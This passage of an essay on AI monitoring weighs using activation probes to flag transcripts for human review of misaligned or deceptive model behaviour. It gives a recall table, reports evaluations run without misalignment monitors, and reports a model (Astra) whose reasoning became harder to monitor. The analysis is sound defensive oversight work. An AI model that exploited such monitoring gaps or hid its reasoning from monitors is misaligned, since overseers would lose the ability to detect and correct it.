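The decision depends largely on what the developer would do without the probe. Suppose the developer has only enough computation to review 14.5% of traffic. That is enough for the arrangement above, in which the reviewer reads the 10% that the probe flags and a random 5% of the rest. Reviewing the same number of transcripts at random would catch 14.5% of true cases, if the reviewer recognises every case it reads.

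| Recall of the probe on the new task | Share of true cases that reach the reviewer |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95.3% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 14.5% |
| 0% (ranks every true case too low) | 5% |

Even a mediocre probe catches about three times as many cases as random review, and a useless one does no worse than random review. Only a probe that gives the cases we are looking for lower scores than the rest does worse, and the random sample limits that loss. This is a good argument for using probes as a filter before the evidence on transfer is complete.

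The July incident adds to the case for using a probe outside its tested tasks. According to Diario TI, it began during evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, so the alternative to a probe was no misalignment monitoring. Other methods may also become less reliable. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that it would probably soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring systems if later models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor in the way Astra's has. OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring.

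The argument for waiting is strongest where the developer can review everything. In that case a probe can only remove true cases from the reviewer's view, and the saving in computation has to justify that loss. Staff may also relax other checks because a probe with a near-perfect test score is running. Experience with existing products doesn't remove these doubts about deception. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), which summarises the Anthropic and Google DeepMind systems, points out that both deal with misuse by people rather than with misaligned models.

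A developer can gather much of the missing evidence by running the probe on live traffic without acting on its scores. Reviewers label a random sample of the traffic, including low-scoring cases, and the developer compares their labels with the alarms the probe would raise at a threshold fixed beforehand. If recall stays close to its level on the tested tasks, the developer can start using the probe to filter traffic where full review is too expensive. The developer can delay automatic blocking until it has measured the false-positive rate for each group of users that blocking would affect.
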